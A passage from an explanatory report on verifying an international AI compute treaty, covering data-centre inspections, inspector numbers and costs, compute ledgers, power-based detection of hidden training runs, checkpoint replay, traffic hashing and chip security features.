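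Data centres that do military work are the hardest to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly optimistic, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let each other's inspectors near their missiles. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Inspectors could count chips in a military data centre in a similar way, with the machines off and everything else hidden. They would still learn how many chips the military had there, which it might want to keep secret. If a government allowed only automated counts in its military halls, the checks would be weakest where it could cheat most easily.

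### Who should do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, studied 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries relied on the other party's inspectors for 58 of 61 mechanisms, according to *Who Watches?*, a companion analysis from Uppsala that counts 31 agreements. In treaties with more members, 53% of the mechanisms used inspectors from the other parties, 26% used inspectors from a body that the treaty created, and 21% used inspectors from an organisation that already existed. International institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

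The sample has only 38 mechanisms from the larger treaties, and several may come from the same treaty. The figures show what governments agreed to, which may differ from what worked best. Still, they suggest that a deal between the United States and China alone would probably start with American and Chinese inspectors. Other countries would have little reason to believe either side's findings, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate. A mixed team might meet both needs, with international staff in charge and an American and a Chinese inspector on every visit.

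In the data, all ten promises not to interfere with a rival's satellites and other national monitoring come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. An AI treaty should include both provisions however many countries join, because a data centre's heat and power lines are much easier to spot if nobody may disguise them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose making continuous monitoring the main check, with visits as a backup. The inspectorate would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteered. Anomalies in the computing data would trigger automatic inspections.

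False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If it monitored 500 sites and wrongly raised an alarm at each one once in 1,000 days, it would produce about 180 false alarms a year, almost as many as the industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025. The real rate is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often other computing would be mistaken for AI training based on power readings alone. Governments should measure the false alarm rate at volunteer sites before they agree to any automatic trigger.

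### Three inspections or seven

Disagreement over the number of inspections can prevent a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

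The gap between three and seven visits a year would look just as small in a treaty on data centres, and might be just as hard to close. If monitoring produced 20 unexplained alarms a year in one country, three visits would settle 15% of them and seven would settle 35%. Neither quota is adequate, and negotiators would do better to reduce the number of alarms than to argue over four more visits. They could also leave routine visits to licensed sites out of the quota and apply it only to visits elsewhere.

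Stationing inspectors permanently at a site avoids the argument about numbers there. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors stayed beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. American inspectors kept monitoring Votkinsk under the START I treaty until 2009. Both governments accepted the arrangement partly because it was reciprocal and had a narrow purpose.

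A gate like the one at Votkinsk would also work for chips. Two inspectors at Tarn's loading bay could check every delivery and every scrapped part. But resident inspectors at a data centre would also have to watch its network connections, because a model, unlike a missile, can be sent out over a cable.

### How many inspectors a treaty would need

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 7,700 H100s. The estimate includes many sites without AI chips, but many AI sites have probably been built since, so 500 is a plausible rough figure for the number of licensed sites.

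Assume four visits a year to each site and an average team of five, since most sites would be much smaller than Tarn's. Each visit takes every inspector ten working days, including travel, preparation and the report. An inspector has 180 days a year for this work after holidays and training. The requirement is

500 sites × 4 visits × 5 people × 10 days ÷ 180 days ≈ 560 inspectors.

Visit rates at existing inspectorates suggest a wide range around this figure. The IAEA makes about 11 visits a year per inspector, and at that rate 190 people could make the 2,000 visits. The OPCW makes about two industry visits a year per inspector, so the same work would take 1,000 people, although OPCW staff also have other duties. The rate for AI inspectors would probably be between these two, because counting chips takes longer than counting fuel assemblies but needs no chemical analysis.

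Keeping one resident inspector's post staffed day and night takes about five people. Two posts at each of the 20 largest sites would need 200 more inspectors, for a total of about 760.

The inspectors' pay could matter more than how many there are. If the inspectorate paid each person $130,000 a year, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for nuclear and chemical inspectors, salaries would cost about $100 million. At $500,000, the bottom of their range for senior engineers at leading AI companies, salaries would cost $380 million. The countries with the most data centres could easily afford that, which is roughly the price of 12,000 H100s. Most inspectors would not need to be AI engineers, because technicians can read serial numbers and examine seals, and a smaller group of specialists could deal with the chips' cryptography and the network.

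*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* likewise estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, if the rules covered only very large AI projects in data centres. A treaty with a low threshold would be much more expensive. Visiting 5,000 sites equally often would take about 5,600 inspectors, not counting resident inspectors. MIRI's plan to move small clusters into shared sites would therefore save much inspection work, but the owners would lose physical control of their chips.

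## Checking what a licensed data centre has computed

A full inventory can show that all of Tarn's chips are in the building, but not whether they were used over the past three months to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Auditors also have to establish what the chips computed between visits. Researchers tested several ways of doing this in 2026, mostly on single chips or in simulations.

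### The computing ledger

Suppose Tarn also has a smaller site with 20,000 H100s, and its licence applies MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. At 40% of top speed, the site's work over 90 days comes to

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Tarn would record every job in a ledger, listing the customer, the purpose, the chips used, the start and end times and the estimated FLOP. An auditor would check as many entries as possible and see how much work remained unexplained. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Tarn would pass if its unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation.

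A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the whole site for about 35 hours, or 1.6% of the quarter's work. To conceal it, Tarn would only have to report that its chips had averaged 39.4% of top speed instead of the true 40%. The auditor's total therefore has to be accurate to well within 1.6%, and even more accurate for larger sites.

| H100s at the site | Work in 90 days (FLOP) | Share that a 10^24 run takes | Share that a 10^25 run takes |
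|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 32% | out of reach |
| 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 700,000 | 2 × 10^27 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Closing the ledger every week would help detect a training run that used the whole site, because 35 hours is about a fifth of a week. But Tarn could spread the same training over the whole quarter using 320 of its chips, and it would then be only 1.6% of each week's work.

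Counting chip-hours also doesn't show how close the chips came to their top speed. A chip running at 40% of top speed may be in use all day but spend much of that time waiting for data, and a second job could use some of the spare capacity. In theory, the unused 60% at Tarn's site is enough for more than 90 runs of 10^24 FLOP a quarter.

### Job records

The records that operators already keep for billing and maintenance are the easiest evidence to get. They show which chips each customer used and for how long, how those chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity the customer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. An auditor can read them without access to anyone's code or data.

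A cloud company's records are good evidence about its customers, since the company usually has no reason to hide a customer's training run. When Tarn trains its own model, though, the records are only Tarn's own account, and the auditor would have to compare them with documents that Tarn doesn't control. If the ledger says that a hospital rented 2,000 chips in March, the hospital's accounts should show the payment.

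### How much a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter that Tarn cannot alter might provide an independent total of the operations performed. Inspectors would need access to the power cables but not to the computers. However, some operations use much more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, and found that an operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values that the chip was multiplying could also nearly double the energy.

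Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The auditor has to allow for the higher figure. An operator whose work really cost the lower one could spend the difference on hidden operations, the cheapest of which cost about 0.51 picojoules:

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2 hidden operations for each declared one.

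The researchers also allowed for uncertainty about idle power and for the limited time on the chip. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measured capacity in 16-bit operations, while hidden work could use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. A real operator might not reach this upper limit. In an experiment with pairs of runs that used the same total energy, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to up to 41% of capacity.

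An auditor could reduce the worst case to 34% by repeating the declared work on trusted chips, to measure the resources it really needs, and observing the original chip's clock speed, but nobody can yet observe clock speed reliably. If the auditor could also assume that any hidden work resembled realistic AI computation and that the chip was never cold and idle, the worst case would fall to 5.9%.

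Tarn's hidden run needs only 0.6% of the site's capacity, so even the best of these figures is about nine times too coarse to detect it. The comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their single-chip calculation to a whole data centre. A meter would still reveal a badly wrong ledger, such as one showing an idle week when the chips drew full power.

### Telling training from running a model

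An auditor would not need an exact total of a data centre's computation if training were easy to recognise. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only a forward pass, in which the input goes through the model and an answer comes out. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the parameters, which mainly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power use dips briefly.

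In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for these differences with a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

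The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It still detected at least 99% of training under three of them. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with small updates to a few of the model's parameters, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a test for the power dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who escaped detection would train more slowly.

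Putting probes on every chip would require a lot of equipment. Chips already measure their own power, temperature and memory use, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tries using these readings instead. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 43% to 87% of the most difficult disguised jobs.

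This method is cheap but relies on software that the operator controls. It would suit a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. A foreign inspector could not rely on it at Tarn's site unless the chips protected the readings from tampering. It also misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. If inspectors classified each of Tarn's 20,000 chips once a day, they could expect about 600 false alarms daily.

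### Watching a whole site

A meter on the building's main supply would need far less equipment. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this pattern and presents software that tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

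The most effective disguise tested was to vary the amount of work between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the software still detected 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computation. At that rate, Tarn's hidden run would take 67 hours instead of 35.

These results assume that training dominates the site's power use. The main job took 90% of the computers' peak power in most of the simulations and never less than 20%, while a slow run on 320 of Tarn's 20,000 chips would take 1.6%. To detect a run that small, inspectors would probably need meters on small groups of racks. They would also have to look for batteries between the meter and the chips, because a battery could smooth the rise and fall in power. Some operators may install batteries anyway to protect the electricity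 grid.

Nobody has yet tested this method at a real data centre. Other jobs that repeat about once a second, including some legitimate kinds of inference, can look like training.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November 2026 paper by Kimpson, describes a method in which the inspector records a chip's electric current while it does its declared jobs, and software later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The inspector does not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. In a test on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters, the software detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

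The software raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each of Tarn's 20,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 55,000 a day. They could choose to respond only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one chip, so could not show how well this would work.

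An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so scientific computing that Tarn had forgotten to declare would also set it off. Kimpson therefore recommends treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

The original recordings also need protection. If inspectors leave out a declared job, the alarm goes off almost continuously whenever the chip does that job, so the mistake is obvious. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. About 90 seconds of it, added to 28 minutes of declared work, made the software completely miss one way of disguising training, without causing any extra false alarms. Inspectors should watch the recording and later run some disguised training of their own to check that the alarm still works.

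### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training changes the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take most of the computation and can run on separate chips. A monitor on one of those chips would correctly report inference, even though the chip was taking part in a training run.

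Suppose a training run uses 10^24 FLOP, 80% of it to generate the model's attempts at tasks. An auditor who counted only the backward passes, their associated forward passes and the updates would find 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the limit. A treaty should therefore also count the computation used to generate attempts. The auditor would then have to distinguish it from the computation used to answer customers, which looks the same on a power meter.

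Checking where a model's output goes can help inspectors distinguish serving customers from reinforcement learning. Answers to customers leave the site. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks go to a scoring program on the site, and the developer regularly has to send new parameters to the chips that produce them. Network records could reveal both the output's destination and these updates. They would be less conclusive at a company that also uses its models internally to write code or run tests, because that output stays on the site too. A company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them months later.

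Gargiulo and Kulp did not record any reinforcement learning. The closest they came was probably their hardest disguise to detect, which put brief updates between long stretches of inference. Similar trials with real reinforcement learning should come before any treaty that relies on power readings.

### Slower links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also avoid having to recognise large training runs by making them impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links could still carry text to customers, which needs little capacity. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, a group would send out about one megabyte a second.

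Training across groups requires sending far more data between them. In a simple version, the groups exchange changes to every parameter after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at one megabyte a second. Sending new parameters to another group for reinforcement learning would take just as long.

A group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. According to Scher and colleagues, MIRI's later draft agreement would let its technical body impose such limits.

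Even with the limits, one group could do 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model in 23 days, and MIRI's draft bans such training only above that amount. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges, which makes the limits less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Slower links would also interfere with lawful services that send out images or video. They would suit a site licensed only for text inference better than one where some training is allowed.

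### Repeating samples of the work

The most direct check on a ledger entry is to do the work again. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind model. Much of the later research builds on his paper. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of check, it would go roughly as follows:

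1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, known as a checkpoint.
2. The developer gives the auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The auditor later picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random and asks for the training data and code between them.
4. Trusted machines start from the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training, and check that they arrive at the later one.

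If enough samples match, the auditor can be fairly confident that the declared run used the data and computation the developer reported. But Tarn could provide perfect checkpoints for a lawful run and say nothing about an unlawful one.

Shavit proposed that chips save hashes of the parameters in their memory and that inspectors examine the logs of randomly chosen chips. If Tarn had used 320 of its 20,000 chips for a hidden run, a sample of about 190 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had used the whole site for 35 hours, every chip's log should contain evidence of the run. The method works only if Tarn cannot alter the chips' firmware, the basic software built into them. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work, and the 2026 taxonomy still places them at the research stage.

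Repeating random jobs would work for inference too. Tarn would save customers' requests and the model's answers, and trusted machines would regenerate some of the answers. If Tarn had entered its hidden run as inference, 1.6% of the ledger would be false. About 190 samples, drawn in proportion to the computation in each job, would again give a 95% chance of finding a false entry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of detecting false records even if only 0.1% of records were false. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the site.

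Repeating 1% of Tarn's work on trusted machines would take about 200 H100s. The cost is modest, but both sides must be sure that the machines give correct results and do not leak customers' data or Tarn's models. Baker and colleagues list building such jointly secured clusters among the tasks that governments still have to complete.

Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because chips round numbers as they add them, and a different order of additions can slightly change the result. Inference can already give identical results if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes this easier. If auditors instead accepted small differences, an operator could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte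 model this way in under three days.

### Recording what leaves the site

Repeating samples of the recorded work confirms what is in the ledger, but a hidden job may have no entry. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on every network connection between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor. Tarn would store the traffic. When the auditor asked about a hash, Tarn would have to send the matching data to a secure facility and show which declared job had produced it.

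Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Splitters in the optical cables would let Tarn check that the auditor received only hashes, and let the auditor check that the device was computing them correctly. Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The device would make it harder to send a banned model out of the building, but it would not stop Tarn from training one inside. Guards would still have to stop people carrying out storage drives. The device would help if the main fear was the spread of a dangerous model, but much less if the model could do harm from inside the site, for example by helping Tarn design its successor.

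Devices on the cables between chips could reveal more, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues think the devices could be added to existing machines. But showing from the traffic that a cluster did only its declared work is still an open problem.

### Security features inside the chips

Chips that kept a reliable record of their own work would make many of these checks unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 can already run a job in a protected area and sign a statement about the software it is using. A large training run uses thousands of chips, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this feature did not yet cover jobs that use many chips together. Nvidia had said it planned to add that.

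Researchers have also proposed three ways for a chip to count its own operations:

- Thousands of small security circuits, spread across the chip, would each stop part of it from working once it had used up its permitted amount of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.
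- The regulator would use the counters that chips already contain. This is the cheapest option but the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults.

A treaty could not rely on such features for five and a half to eight years, because chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The second design might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips.

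Chip security features have often failed. Researchers repeatedly broke into SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors that the company had sold as secure. A government that wanted to cheat would have physical possession of the chips and years to study them. Inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in a rival country, whether they were Chinese inspectors checking American chips or American inspectors checking Huawei's. Independent experts could examine the designs, but proving that a factory followed them is much harder.

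### How soon an auditor could use these methods

The table compares the methods. The readiness column combines the judgements of the studies above with the results of the 2026 trials.

| Method | What it could show | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | what the operator says it ran | billing and job logs | usable now |
| Power totals | large errors in the ledger | power cables | usable now, but too coarse for a 10^24 run |
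| Power patterns | whether work looks like training or like the declared job | probes on chips or racks | tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Slow links | that groups of chips could not easily train together | cables and switches | possible soon with external equipment |
| Checkpoints | that a declared training run took place as described | parameters, data and code, on trusted machines | needs research |
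| Repeated samples | that ledger entries are true | saved requests and answers, on trusted machines | works under controlled conditions |
| Traffic hashes | which declared jobs produced the data that left | every outside connection | design only |
| Chip security features | what software ran, or how many FLOP | new or modified chips | 5.5 to 8 years |

In the main studies, researchers broadly agree that the technical methods are not ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that operators could probably evade the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. Also in 2025, Harack and others at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed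 recording the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster. Cankaya and colleagues developed this idea into their design.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Researchers have since published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but only for single chips and simulated sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that operators might disguise their work to fool monitoring software, and says that methods for proving which data a developer used also need more research. Outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in it in 2026. The next trials should therefore take place at a working data centre, with a separate team trying to hide training from the inspectors.

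Inspectors also need to plan for false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold of their day-long test of a site's power so that about one compliant site in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm each day, or about 180 a year across 500 sites. If inspectors stopped all of Tarn's chips for a day to investigate, the lost computing time would be worth nearly $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would be better to check the logs and repeat a few samples first, and stop the chips only if these checks did not explain the alarm.

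Switching the chips off is also the last resort when no method gives enough assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven used on-site inspectors, but only three included repeating declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent violations at known sites even with imperfect monitoring, because the inspectors could cut the power to a whole building. This approach is technically sound, but it gives a government an easy way to harm a foreign competitor. A treaty should require the inspectorate to state which ledger entries it could not verify, and should provide for compensating the operator if the suspicion proves unfounded.
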